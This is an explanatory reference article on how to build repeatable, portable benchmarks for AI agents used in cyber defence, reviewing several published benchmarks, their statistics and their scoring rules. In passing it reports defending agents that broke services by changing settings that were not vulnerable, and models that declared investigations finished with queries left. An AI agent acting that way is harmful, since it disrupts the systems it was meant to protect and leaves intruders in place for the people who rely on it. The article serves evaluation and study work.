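# Repeatable evaluation of generative AI agents for cyber defence, and benchmarks that many organisations can run

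## What an agent evaluation is, and why defenders have no common one

A generative AI agent is a generative AI model joined to software that lets it use tools and act over many turns towards a goal. Security teams use such agents to investigate alerts, hunt for intruders, and find and patch software flaws. Evaluating an agent means giving it such tasks under known conditions and scoring how well it does them. Organisations have no common test for this. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in its technology assessment *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing what generative AI can do in cyber attack or defence.

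GAO reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed people from agencies, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. These are reasonable ways to establish what a field accepts, but they don't show how good any particular test is. Earlier in the year, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, had reached almost the same conclusion. Their report, *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), adds that there is no accepted way to track how these abilities change over time. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in an Institute for Security and Technology survey of 111 national security experts, more than eight in ten thought AI "very likely" to improve every defensive capability listed. Respondents also complained that the government has no reliable way to benchmark the most advanced models.

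In July 2026, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) described new cyber benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) from the testing lab Irregular and the companies Wiz and Vals AI. Each measures a different aspect of attack. US agencies also had a deadline of 1 August to set up their own benchmarking process, but it was to be classified, so a hospital could not use it to check a product before buying it.

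The tilt towards attack probably exists because attack is easier to test. The National Academies point out that an attacker's work can be compressed into a few steps, while a defender must validate alerts, coordinate teams and repair complex systems without breaking them. A test of attack can end when the agent reaches a restricted network. It is much less clear when a test of defence should end or what counts as success.

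One of the 16 policy options GAO offers legislators, agencies, standards bodies and industry is to expand AI testing environments. Cyber ranges, closed networks on which people practise attack and defence, already provide some of what such environments need. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) describes a four-day exercise at the Ohio Cyber Range Institute that brought together the National Guard, state agencies and private firms, and quotes experts who think such ranges can also help people understand AI. An exercise supplies machines and a scenario, but to serve as an evaluation it would also need a starting state that staff can restore exactly and a fixed way of scoring.

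Another option is to validate the output of AI security tools before and during deployment. Validating during deployment shifts work from the vendor to the customer, which has to run the test on its own systems and repeat it whenever the tool changes. Repeating the test is useful only if its results are comparable. A further option would restrict autonomous and "nondeterministic" AI in consequential functions until it has been certified. GAO defines nondeterministic systems as those that may give different outputs for identical inputs, and it includes generative AI among them. Certifying such a system requires an agreed test that accounts for this variability, which GAO found to be missing.

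### The parts of an evaluation

Two British exercises illustrate how defenders now use agents. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine government organisations used AI models to search public code for flaws. One team ran each repository through six agent stages, each challenging the previous stage's work, and a person then checked every line of the result. The teams found 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model usage fees. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes running an agent in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. One model chained five steps into an attack that gave an ordinary user access to other people's data, and finding it cost under £150.

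These are useful results, but neither is a benchmark score. Nobody knows how many weaknesses the nine organisations' code contained, so the 407 cannot be expressed as a share of the total. Each team also built its own tools, so the count is little help in judging which approach was better.

An invented but ordinary alert shows what a proper test has to specify. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches individual machines for signs of attack and can block or isolate them, flags a laptop in an accounts department because Word has just started PowerShell, a command-line tool it rarely needs to start. The alert goes to an agent in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors the organisation's systems and responds to attacks. The agent pulls the list of programs that ran on the laptop and finds that the PowerShell command fetched a file from an unfamiliar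 address. It searches the network logs for that address and finds a second laptop that contacted it. It then checks both users' sign-in records and finds that one of their accounts logged in to a file server shortly afterwards, from a machine its owner never uses. The agent reports an intrusion that reached two laptops and one account, and recommends isolating the laptops and resetting the account's password.

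To turn this into a test, someone stages the same intrusion on machines where they know exactly what happened, then gives the agent the alert.

| Part | What it is | In the alert example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The generative AI that reads the conversation so far and produces the next message or tool call | A commercial model that the SOC rents over the internet |
| Scaffold | The software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and a stopping rule | Instructions to work as an analyst, three search tools, a limit of 40 turns |
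| Environment | The machines, data and services on which the agent acts | The laptops, the file server, and their telemetry (the logs and event data that security products collect) |
| Task | The starting point and the goal | The alert, and an instruction to decide whether it is an attack and what it reached |
| Grader | The code, model or person that turns a finished run into a score | A script that compares the agent's list of machines and accounts with the true list |
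| Trajectory | The full record of a run | Every search, every log line that came back, and the final report |

A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. The test harness is the software that starts the environment, runs the agent, records what happens and calls the grader. AISI built its probing agent in Inspect, its own open-source harness, so using an agent for defence can differ little from evaluating one.

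An agent is a model and its scaffold together, so a score quoted by model name alone leaves out part of what was tested. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. With the same sampling settings, Devstral-2, which its makers tuned for coding, solved an average of 63.5% of the tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. Software repair is only one part of defence, and other models showed much smaller gaps, but a difference of nearly 29 points is larger than many of the differences between models that buyers weigh. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre similarly concluded from practice that many leading models scanned code comparably well when they had a good structure around them.

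### Four properties that come apart

When people call a test "reliable" or "sound", they often mean several things at once. Four properties need separate names because a test can have one and lack another.

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability that the test's designers set out to measure. Repeatability is agreement between results when the same team repeats the test under the same conditions. A test can be repeatable without being valid. Suppose the person who wrote the answer key for the staged intrusion missed the second laptop. The test would then pass an agent that stops after the first laptop and fail one that investigates properly. More runs would not expose the mistake, because they would all use the same faulty key and produce the same wrong ranking.

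Just as often, the task is sound and its key is correct, but the result of a single run is not repeatable. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 60%, two single runs will give the same result only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 for two successes plus 0.4 × 0.4 for two failures). The team should have reported an average over many runs, which would vary far less than the single result it reported. Repeatability is therefore a property of the reported result, and two runs can take different routes through the logs without reducing it.

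Reproducibility means that a different team repeating the test with its own equipment gets results that agree with the original ones. A bank might build a test from an intrusion it suffered. Its investigators spent weeks on the case and know what happened, and the scores match its senior analysts' opinions of each agent. But the logs are full of customers' names and cannot be shared, so the test may be excellent, but nobody outside the bank can check it. AISI's exercise has a somewhat similar limitation. Anyone can download Inspect, but the test environment was AISI's own platform. Because the engineers then fixed the flaws, even AISI could repeat the test only by restoring the old, vulnerable configuration.

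A benchmark is portable if organisations other than its makers can run it in their own settings and still measure the same thing. This is a stricter requirement than reproducibility. Suppose the bank replaces the real names with invented ones and publishes the whole environment as a package of virtual machines. A university runs the package and gets the same scores, so the result is reproducible. A hospital, though, wants to know how the agent would do on the hospital's systems. It replays the intrusion through its own EDR product, which labels the same events differently and keeps logs for seven days instead of the bank's thirty. The trace that led to the second laptop is no longer in the logs. The agent's low score therefore partly reflects the hospital's log retention, and the hospital learns very little about the agent from it.

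For a security team, making a test reproducible can conflict with making it realistic. The easiest way to make a test reproducible is to freeze everything in a sealed package, which is the setting least like the buyer's own network. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warns that evaluation in synthetic environments gives only a limited understanding of real use, and that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

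### Why a quiz is easier to repeat than an investigation

Many security benchmarks consist of questions, which avoids most of these difficulties. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) separates static benchmarks, which test knowledge of topics such as threat intelligence and types of vulnerability, from execution-based ones, in which the AI works directly with code or systems. A static benchmark needs only a file of questions, but it leaves out most of what an agent does. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a short briefing on AI agents, had already cautioned that many existing evaluation methods do not suit agents because they do not account for how agents interact with the systems around them.

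That interaction also makes an agent test hard to repeat. If a model takes a quiz of 20 separate questions twice and gives the same answer 95% of the time, 19 of the 20 answers will match on average. The total score will barely change, because each answer affects only one mark. If an agent runs a 20-step investigation twice, and at each step makes the same choice 95% of the time when it has seen the same things up to that point, the chance that the two runs match at every step is 0.95^20, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases the runs diverge at some step, and from then on the agent reads different logs and faces different choices. Some of those runs will still reach the same verdict, but a single odd choice early in an investigation can decide the whole result.

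The notation of Bjarnason and colleagues makes the mechanism plain. In the scaffolds they tested, the text that the model reads grows at every step by one rule:

$$C_{k+1} = C_k \oplus G_k \oplus R_k$$

Here C is the model's full input at step k (at the first step, only the opening prompt), G is what it generates, R is the environment's reply, and ⊕ means joining end to end. A different search at the first step returns different logs, and both the search and the logs stay in the input for the rest of the run. In repeated runs, trajectories often split within the first few per cent of their tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Setting the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to zero did not prevent this. In ten such runs, one agent's score still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Small differences in how the model's servers do arithmetic are enough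 to start a split.

An agent that looks things up is a closer parallel to alert investigation. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, put 739 questions about software products to a working documentation assistant, ten times each. It found the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. For each pair of runs that ended in different answers, they identified the first step that differed. In 43.9% of the pairs that step was a search, and often the only difference was how many searches the agent launched at the start. In 18%, every step matched until the agent worded its final answer. They give no matching run-to-run figures for a simpler system that searches once, so the study doesn't show how much of the instability comes from letting the agent choose its own steps.

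Longer tasks leave more room for results to vary between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office work in real business applications, found the widest spread between runs on complex tasks that cross several applications, and the narrowest on simple operations in one. Consistent scores can still be low, as when one model scored 0.10 on an expense claim in all three of its runs.

Unlike a documentation assistant, a defensive agent can also change what it sees next by acting on the machines it is investigating. If the agent in the alert example isolates the first laptop at its third step, the intruder loses the connection and may never sign in to the file server. If it waits until the tenth step, the sign-in is in the logs. Both runs began with the same alert on the same machines, but the grader checks them against the same list of affected accounts, which is correct for only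 one of them.

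## Turning a defender's job into test tasks

An agent that can isolate machines can change the evidence used to grade it. Recorded logs avoid this problem because the agent can't alter them, but a test on recorded logs can't measure how well the agent would contain an attack. Which limitation matters more depends on the decision the test has to inform, so whoever builds the test should write that decision down first.

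Suppose the head of a SOC must choose between two agents. A test that is tidier than her own network may still rank them correctly. But if she must decide whether one agent may close low-priority alerts with nobody checking, she needs to know how often it would close a real attack among alerts like hers, and a ranking doesn't give her that rate. Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction about scores on *CyberSOCEval*, their benchmark of exam questions on security material. They offer the scores as a relative signal about any two systems, and warn against reading them as a forecast of accuracy in a particular organisation.

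### From the job to the task

Once the decision is settled, the designer describes the job as people do it now, in order, and notes which steps depend on earlier ones. For example, *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) divides threat hunting into 30 tasks, from working out who is behind an attack to responding to it, and maps the dependencies between them. The dependencies matter because a designer who cuts the job into separate questions gives away earlier answers. In the example of the infected laptops, the question "Which account did the intruder use on the file server?" reveals that the intruder reached the file server, which an analyst would have had to find out.

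The description also determines what the agent must submit. For an alert, this might be a verdict and a list of affected machines. In Microsoft's *CTI-REALM*, which covers writing detection rules, the agent reads threat reports, explores telemetry and must produce working rules.

The designer then lists the evidence the agent would have when it starts work, and what would be missing. *APTInvestBench* (2026) is a good model. In one condition, the agent starts with a queue of three alerts, some of which may be unrelated false positives, and isn't told which belong to the incident. If it finds no record of an alert, it can't conclude that the alert was false, because the logs may not have kept the record. *LEGION* (November 2026) gives the agent simulated versions of an analyst's tools, including log search, EDR, the email gateway and identity records.

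Small changes in the evidence given to an agent can turn a hard task into an easy one. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* counts the inputs as one of four parts of any cyber evaluation, along with the target, the tools and the grader, because they set the difficulty. Yan's examples mostly concern attack. In CyberGym, for instance, the agent gets the finished patch at the easiest level and only the flawed code at the hardest. Inputs also set the difficulty of defence tasks, though the designers don't always state this.

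To set the ground truth, the task designer establishes what really happened, independently of any agent. Staging the attack is the safest way to do this, because the designer then has a full list of the attacker's actions. However, some of those actions may have left no traces in the logs that the agent can see. A simple check is to have an analyst who did not build the task work through it with the same evidence. The task may be impossible if the analyst can't reach the answer, and the answer key is wrong if the analyst finds something that is not in it, such as a second laptop.

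The last step is to define success and harm. For alerts, the main harms are missed attacks and false alarms, and the mix of cases in a test can hide the false alarms. Suppose an agent escalates 80% of real attacks and 10% of harmless alerts. On a test with 50 of each, it escalates 40 attacks and 5 harmless alerts, so 89% of its escalations are right. In a SOC that gets 1,000 alerts a day, 5 of them real, the same agent escalates 4 attacks and about 100 harmless alerts, so only about 4% of its escalations are right. Designers should therefore report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that each organisation can apply them to its own mix of alerts.

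An agent that acts on machines can do harm by causing outages. For example, it can stop any attack on a web server by switching the server off. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a contest between attacking and defending agents. The defender has to find the flaw, patch it and then verify that the system still works, and the score depends on whether the attack succeeds.

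### Three kinds of task

Most tests of defensive AI use one of three kinds of task, which differ greatly in what evaluators can learn from them and in the resources needed to repeat them.

| Kind of task | What the agent gets | What a score can show | What a repeat needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A document or log, and a question about it | Whether the model understands evidence that someone else has already found | The question file and the model fees |
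| Recorded logs | A searchable store of past events | Whether the agent can find and connect the evidence itself | The same data, the same search tool and the same limit on searches |
| Live defence | Control of running machines under attack | Whether the agent can stop an attacker without breaking the service | Machines in the same starting state, and an attacker of the same strength |

### Exam questions

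CyberSOCEval, which Meta and the security company CrowdStrike published in September 2025, has two parts. For the malware part, the team ran malicious Windows programs in a sandbox, an isolated machine that logs everything a program does. The model gets the log and a multiple-choice question about it, and there are 609 of these questions. For the threat intelligence part, the model reads page images of a published report on an attack group, a piece of malware or a vulnerability, then answers questions about the report. This part has 588 questions on 45 reports. Llama models drafted nearly all the questions in both parts, and security experts checked every one.

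A model earns the mark only if it ticks all the right options and no wrong ones. This makes guessing almost worthless. If a guesser first picks at random how many of nine options to tick, and then which ones, the chance of full marks on a question with K right options is

$$\Pr(\text{full marks} \mid K) = \frac{1}{9} \cdot \frac{1}{\binom{9}{K}}$$

Over the whole malware part this comes to 0.63%. Always ticking exactly one option does better, at 4.3%, because 236 of the questions have a single right answer. The models that Deason and colleagues tested, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, scored between 23% and 34% on malware and between 43% and 53% on threat intelligence, where guessing scores 2% to 3%. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did not get the large boost they get in mathematics and coding. All these models date from 2025 or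 earlier, and the team noted that it had not tested GPT-5 or Claude 4, so the scores are of little use for judging what AI can do now.

Deason and colleagues chose the exam format to make results as repeatable and easy to interpret as possible, and openly accepted some loss of realism. A high score shows that a model can read a malware log when given the log and a sensible question, but not that it would have looked for the log itself.

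Even an exam doesn't suit every organisation or model equally well. Many of the sandbox logs fill 128,000 tokens or more. If every malware prompt were that long, one pass through the 609 questions would take about 78 million tokens. Stripping the logs down makes no statistically significant difference to the scores, but the shorter prompts still run to about 32,000 tokens. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reported only the threat intelligence part because its models had been trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens. The questions may also be biased, since Llama models may find questions written by other Llama models easier to answer.

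Outsiders improved the benchmark by running it, though. Microsoft's security AI evaluation group found a bug in the malware code, and Deason and colleagues corrected their published scores in October 2025. Security experts at two companies had missed the error, which is a fairly strong argument for releasing tests that other people can run.

### Recorded logs

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, April 2026) provides the clearest example of an investigation with no question to guide it. Its raw material is 106 recordings of real attack procedures from a public collection. A procedure is a specific way of carrying out an attacker's technique, such as copying passwords from a machine's memory. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue, groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's goals, such as getting in, stealing credentials and moving to other machines.

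A simulator assembles recordings into a campaign, shifts their timestamps and disguises the names in them. It produces a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The altered timestamps and names make it harder for a model to recognise a recording from its training data. The simulator is deterministic, so the same settings always produce the same data and every agent can work from identical evidence.

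The agent searches this database by writing queries in SQL, the standard database language. According to Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs*, it gets a threat briefing and at most 50 queries. Nobody tells it how many malicious events there are. It uses the results of each query to decide what to search for next, then submits the exact timestamps of the events it believes to be malicious. The grader compares these with a key that the designers derived from Sigma rules, an open format for rules that pick out suspicious log records, so no person or model has to judge the answer. If the case of the infected laptops were in the database, the agent would get no credit for a correct written account of it. It would have to submit the exact times when Word started PowerShell, when the download happened, and when each later sign-in occurred.

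Chona and colleagues ran five models on 26 campaigns that together covered 105 of the 106 procedures. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of malicious events on average, and no run by any model found them all. To pass, a model had to reach 50% recall (the share of malicious material it finds) on every tactic. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level on 5 of 13 tactics, while GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached it on none.

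A larger round covered 11 models and more than 880 runs. Black Hat MEA reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of flags at $17.98 a run, GPT-5 found 2.24% at $1.07, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% at $0.19. Running each of the 26 campaigns once would cost about $467 with the most expensive of the three and $5 with the cheapest. Some models treated the investigation as complete and stopped with queries left. An exam could not have revealed this behaviour, which would leave the intruder in place in a real investigation.

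Press reports mostly carried a much higher figure. Security Today (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 detected an average of 46% of attack evidence per tactic, and 63% on its strongest tactic. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* reported this as 46% success. An average over tactics can be much higher than the share of all events found. If one tactic left 10 events in the logs and another left 990, an agent that found 9 of the 10 and 10 of the 990 would average about 46% per tactic but find 1.9% of the events. Anyone who quotes a score from this benchmark needs to say whether it is the average per tactic or the share of all events.

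The low event score also overstates the failure somewhat. A SOC can often start its response from a single well-chosen event, so an agent that flags 4% of the events in an intrusion may still have caught the intrusion. Because the answer key comes from Sigma rules, an ordinary detection engine loaded with the same rules should come close to full marks, while an agent that spots something malicious outside them gets no credit for it. The pass mark covers only recall, so an agent could reach it by flagging nearly everything, unless the harness penalises wrong flags. A limit on false alarms seems at least as necessary as this pass mark, which Chona and colleagues call the minimum for letting an agent work in a SOC unsupervised.

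Simbian, the company behind the benchmark, sells AI agents for SOCs. It concluded that models fail on their own and need a sophisticated harness (roughly what this reference calls a scaffold), which is what it sells. It claims that its own system is 95% accurate in customers' networks, but it doesn't describe a test that anyone could repeat. None of this makes the benchmark wrong, and a fixed key leaves little room for favouritism in the marking. But the models ran in a very simple scaffold, so the result applies to that combination of model and scaffold.

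Newer models have done far better on a different set of recorded logs. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, July 2026) used Boss of the SOC, a public contest from the log-search company Splunk. Its 31 scored questions concern a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional firm. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.4%. Searching more did not help much. DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,938 tool calls and earned 73.9%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made 603.

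Better models explain only part of the gap between 4% and 94%. In the Splunk contest, the agent learns from every question that something happened and what kind of thing to look for. For 23 of the 31 questions, it also gets context from earlier ones. After a wrong answer, it gets a hint, for which it loses points. The data has also been public since 2017, and some models seem to have learned it in training. With only the question and no tools, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%, against 14.6% for Claude Fable 5. Kassianik and colleagues therefore recommend the contest as a reproducible test bed but advise against treating it as a clean leaderboard.

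*SecRespond* (2026), also from July, suggests that the missing pointers matter a lot. Its agents get a copy of the disk from a compromised cloud machine, along with a security product's alerts and scan results. They have to report every intrusion and weakness and plan the repair. The 23 models reliably found the problems that alerts had exposed, but struggled to search the disk for intrusions that had set off no alert. None fully detected and repaired the damage on any of the ten machines.

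### Live defence

A designer needs running machines and an opponent to test whether an agent would have stopped an attack, because recorded logs can't show this. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set agents against each other in 23 matches of 15 minutes each on Hack The Box, a commercial platform for security contests. Each team had an identical vulnerable Linux machine and two agents, one to attack and one to defend. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had administrator access to its own team's machine, while the attacker started with only the address of the opposing team's machine. The platform awarded points for keeping services available and for capturing "flags", which are secret strings hidden on the machines.

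The 23 matches give 46 results for defence, and these depend heavily on what counts as success:

| What the defender had to achieve | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patch at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patch, and keep services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patch, keep services available, and suffer no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders often made services unavailable by changing things that were not vulnerable, such as remote login settings. On the loosest definition of successful defence, defence did better than attack, since attackers got into only 28.3% of machines. On either of the stricter definitions, Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference. They describe this as near-parity, but 46 results are too few to show that. When defenders had to patch and keep services up, the data are consistent with anything from a 14-point advantage for defence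 to a 22-point advantage for attack.

People also had to redirect the agents, so the runs were not fully autonomous. Hack The Box does not list the vulnerabilities on its machines, so when an attack failed, nobody could be sure whether the defender had stopped it or the attacker had failed to find a vulnerability. Some of the seven complete successes may therefore owe more to a weak attacker than to a good defender.

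A run with no defender helps to separate the two. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker first took all 6 machines on a small undefended network and 20 of 30 on a larger one. The researchers then added defending agents in three different arrangements and measured how much worse the attacker did. The attacker also has to attempt the attacks, because any defender would look perfect against one that refuses. In another part of their study, Kassianik and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 three runs at each of 39 attack challenges, and it refused in all 117 runs.

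*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* packages the contest format as ten containerised machines of rising difficulty, with an automatic check of services every 60 seconds. A team earns 13 points for each round in which its services stay up and 100 or 200 for each flag, but loses points when services fail. In 20-minute matches on all ten machines, GPT-5 won 40% of the time, tied 40% and lost 20%. Claude Sonnet 4 won 20%, tied 50% and lost 30%. The benchmark's maker, Alias Robotics, also entered its own model, alias1, which won 25%, tied 45% and lost 30%.

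They compare these results with scores of around 70% or higher on knowledge questions and conclude that knowing about security is very different from being able to do it. That is plausible, but a win rate can't measure the difference. If two equally good teams tie half their matches, each will win only a quarter, however skilled they are. Total points are also misleading, because they combine attack and defence. In one of the Hack The Box matches, a team won by capturing both flags, though it earned only 50 of the 200 points for availability. The defence points alone are more useful to someone buying a defensive agent.

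Live contests let evaluators compare AI agents with people. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports that Claude often finished in the top quarter of contests designed for humans, but behind the best teams on the hardest challenges. In some of these contests, such as the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams defend networks against live attackers. But each contest happens once, with one set of opponents, so nobody can rerun it to check the result or test next year's model.

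As a compromise, *NRT-Bench* (2026) records an AI attacker's moves against AI operators of simulated control rooms, then replays the same moves against every defender. Any difference in the results then comes from the defender and its settings. The replay does not measure the worst case, because a real attacker would adapt to each defender's weak points. It is also less suited to jobs in which the defender can block the attacker's later moves. If a defender cuts off the first laptop, for example, the recorded attacker's next command to that laptop no longer makes sense.

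### Objections, and what a recorded test still does well

The best-known criticism of these benchmarks is SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*. SentinelLABS is the research arm of SentinelOne, which sells EDR software and AI tools for SOCs, so it gains if buyers distrust public scores for general-purpose models. It reviewed four benchmarks, including CyberSOCEval and Microsoft's ExCyTIn-Bench, in which an agent queries the logs of a fictional company. It objects that the benchmarks test isolated tasks, whereas a SOC works through a queue of alerts, moves between partly related incidents, and decides under time pressure with incomplete logs. In a benchmark, someone has already chosen the right question, and a wrong answer has no consequences. None of the four measures how long detection, containment or repair takes.

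This critique is largely right about exam questions, and Deason and colleagues concede much of it. It applies less to tests in which the agent has to decide what to look for, such as the Cyber Defense Benchmark and *APTInvestBench*. SentinelLABS also overstates its case in places. It writes in its summary that all of today's benchmarks use language models to evaluate other language models, but a script marks CyberSOCEval by exact match, as SentinelLABS acknowledges further down. The malware scores it quotes for CyberSOCEval, from the teens to the high 20s, are lower than the corrected scores.

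Measuring the whole workflow partly measures the organisation, so another organisation can't repeat the test. For example, the time to contain an attack depends on how many analysts are on shift, who has to approve isolating a server, and how quickly that person responds. The whole workflow is the right thing to measure in a pilot before deployment, but a narrower task with fixed evidence is more useful for choosing which agents to pilot, because every agent faces the same test.

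The other objection is that the public tests have become too easy for current models. In July 2026, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, who called public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". He said his company's agents had beaten every one of them within four weeks. Armadin sells AI attack testing, so Slater has a commercial interest in the claim, but published scores have also risen sharply. On Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, the best unguided score among the first models tested was 17.5%, according to Yan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 46% in CAIBench in 2025, and GPT-5.5 reached 94.1% in the July 2026 tests by Kassianik and colleagues. The scaffolds differed, but that is unlikely to explain so large a rise.

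Cybench and most of the other tests in that report measure attack skills. Defence tests with open-ended tasks had more room for scores to improve when results were last published, though that may soon change. The Cyber Defense Benchmark scores date from April 2026 and come from models that their makers have since replaced. A buyer should rerun the test on current models before repeating the claim that AI can't hunt for intruders.

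A saturated test can no longer separate the best agents, but it can still identify a bad one. An agent that can't interpret a malware log it is given is unlikely to do better when it has to find the log first. A recorded test is also cheap enough to run every week, and it can reveal unannounced changes. Kassianik and colleagues ran three GPT-5.6 models on the Splunk contest twice, before and after OpenAI verified their account for security work. The model names stayed the same, but Sol's score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, Terra's from 92.1% to 77.9%, and Luna's from 83.7% to 71.2%. They could not establish the cause, since the date and the provider's systems may also have changed. A SOC that depended on one of these models would still want to know about the drop.

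## Scoring work that takes many steps

An investigation is a chain of steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. The simplest model treats the steps as independent. If a task takes n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, then

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

At p = 0.95, the agent completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time, compared with 82% at p = 0.99. The model explains why an agent that looks reliable at each step can still fail most long tasks. But it gives poor forecasts, because it assumes that agents never recover from mistakes and that mistakes are independent of each other.

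Agents often recover from failed steps. Suppose an agent with p = 0.95 notices 80% of its failed steps and retries each of those once, with the same chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the 20-step task succeeds with probability 0.988^20, or about 79%.

Whether an agent notices a mistake depends a lot on whether the environment reveals it. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) includes a full run in which GPT-4o queried a column that didn't exist, got an error message, looked up the right name and carried on. A false belief produces no error message, and *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of general agent tasks, describes an agent that failed to correct one. The agent had to name the most-cited author of the first article in a journal volume, but it mistook the last article for the first. It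 then opened the full contents list, which showed the right article, and still answered with an author of the wrong one.

Mistakes also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent never fails a step on the half of its tasks that are familiar, and gets each step right 90% of the time on the other half. Its average step success is still 95%, but it completes (1 + 0.9^20)/2, or 56%, of its 20-step tasks, instead of the 36% it would complete if mistakes were spread evenly. An evaluator therefore can't work out the success rate of a whole investigation from the average success rate of its steps, and has to run the investigation.

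### Four ways to mark the same run

In the case of the two infected laptops, an agent might find both laptops and see the later sign-in to the file server, but name the wrong account in its report. There are four common ways to score this run.

| Method | What it rewards | What it misses | How repeatable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcome only | A correct answer, or machines left in the right state | How close a failed run came, and whether a correct answer was luck | The marking is very repeatable if a script does it, but pass-or-fail results vary a lot between single runs |
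| Checkpoints | Reaching set points along the way | Good routes that skip a checkpoint, and evidence the agent saw but did not use | High if a script checks each point, though a limit on turns can change the score |
| Partial credit along a known solution path | Finding facts that lie on the designer's route | Progress by any other route | High with exact matching, lower if an AI model decides whether a fact is present |
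| Judgement of the whole trajectory | Sound method as well as results | Whatever the record leaves out, and false claims that sound plausible | Usually the lowest, because the same grader can give the same run different marks |

Scoring by outcome gives the run zero, the same as a run that did nothing, which does not help an engineer improve the agent. But zero may be the right mark for a SOC deciding whether the agent can work alone, because resetting the wrong account leaves the intruder with a working password. With four checkpoints (first laptop, second laptop, file server, account), the run would earn three quarters of the marks. Partial credit depends on the scoring rule, and a judge reading the whole trajectory could reasonably give almost any mark in between.

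### ExCyTIn-Bench and partial credit

ExCyTIn-Bench, from Microsoft and its university partners, is the clearest example of scoring along a known path. The team staged eight attacks, each modelled on a real one, in the cloud systems of a fictional company, Alpine Ski House. They collected 57 tables of logs covering sign-ins, email, devices and networks, and put them in a database that the agent queries in SQL.

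The questions come from a graph of each attack, whose nodes are alerts and "entities" such as accounts, files and IP addresses. A link joins each alert to every entity it mentions, so two alerts about the same account are two links apart. To make a question, software picks two alerts. One alert and two of its entities form the background that the agent gets. The answer is an entity linked to the other alert, as far as possible from the starting point. A language model then writes the question and turns the shortest path through the graph into a step-by-step solution. The model was OpenAI's o1, according to SC Media's *Microsoft announces open-source benchmark for AI agent cybersecurity investigations*. The method yields up to 7,542 questions, and the team kept 589 for testing.

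This method is useful to anyone building a similar test because the answers come from recorded alerts rather than a model's opinion, and an organisation could apply it to its own alerts. But every question is about something a security product has already detected. When Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables, GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. When they left only the alert tables, it rose to 0.459. The benchmark is therefore a better test of following up alerts than of finding an intruder who set none off.

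A correct final answer earns 1. If the answer is wrong, the grader looks in it for the results of earlier steps in the solution, working backwards. The result of the step just before the answer is worth 0.4, the one before that 0.16, then 0.064, and so on:

$$r = \sum_{j=1}^{m-1} 0.4^{\,j}\, x_{m-j}$$

Here m is the number of steps in the solution, and x_i is 1 if the submitted answer contains the result of step i and 0 if it doesn't. The terms add up to less than two thirds however many steps there are, so a wrong answer scores well below a right one.

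One question starts from a sign-in through an anonymous IP address and asks for the SID (the code Windows uses to identify an account) of the account behind a suspicious inbox rule. The written solution has two steps: find the user's ID, then use it to look up the SID. The algorithm checks the submitted answer and not the agent's queries, so an agent that stops after the first step and submits the user ID gets 0.4. An agent that finds the user ID but then submits only a wrong SID gets 0, even though it did more of the work.

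Under the benchmark's published algorithm, an action earns credit only if its result appears in the final answer. An agent that lists everything it found can therefore outscore a terse one that did the same investigation. Public descriptions of the benchmark give a different impression. Microsoft (2025) announced it as providing "step-by-step reward signals for each investigative action", and SC Media wrote that agents earn marks for the logical steps they take.

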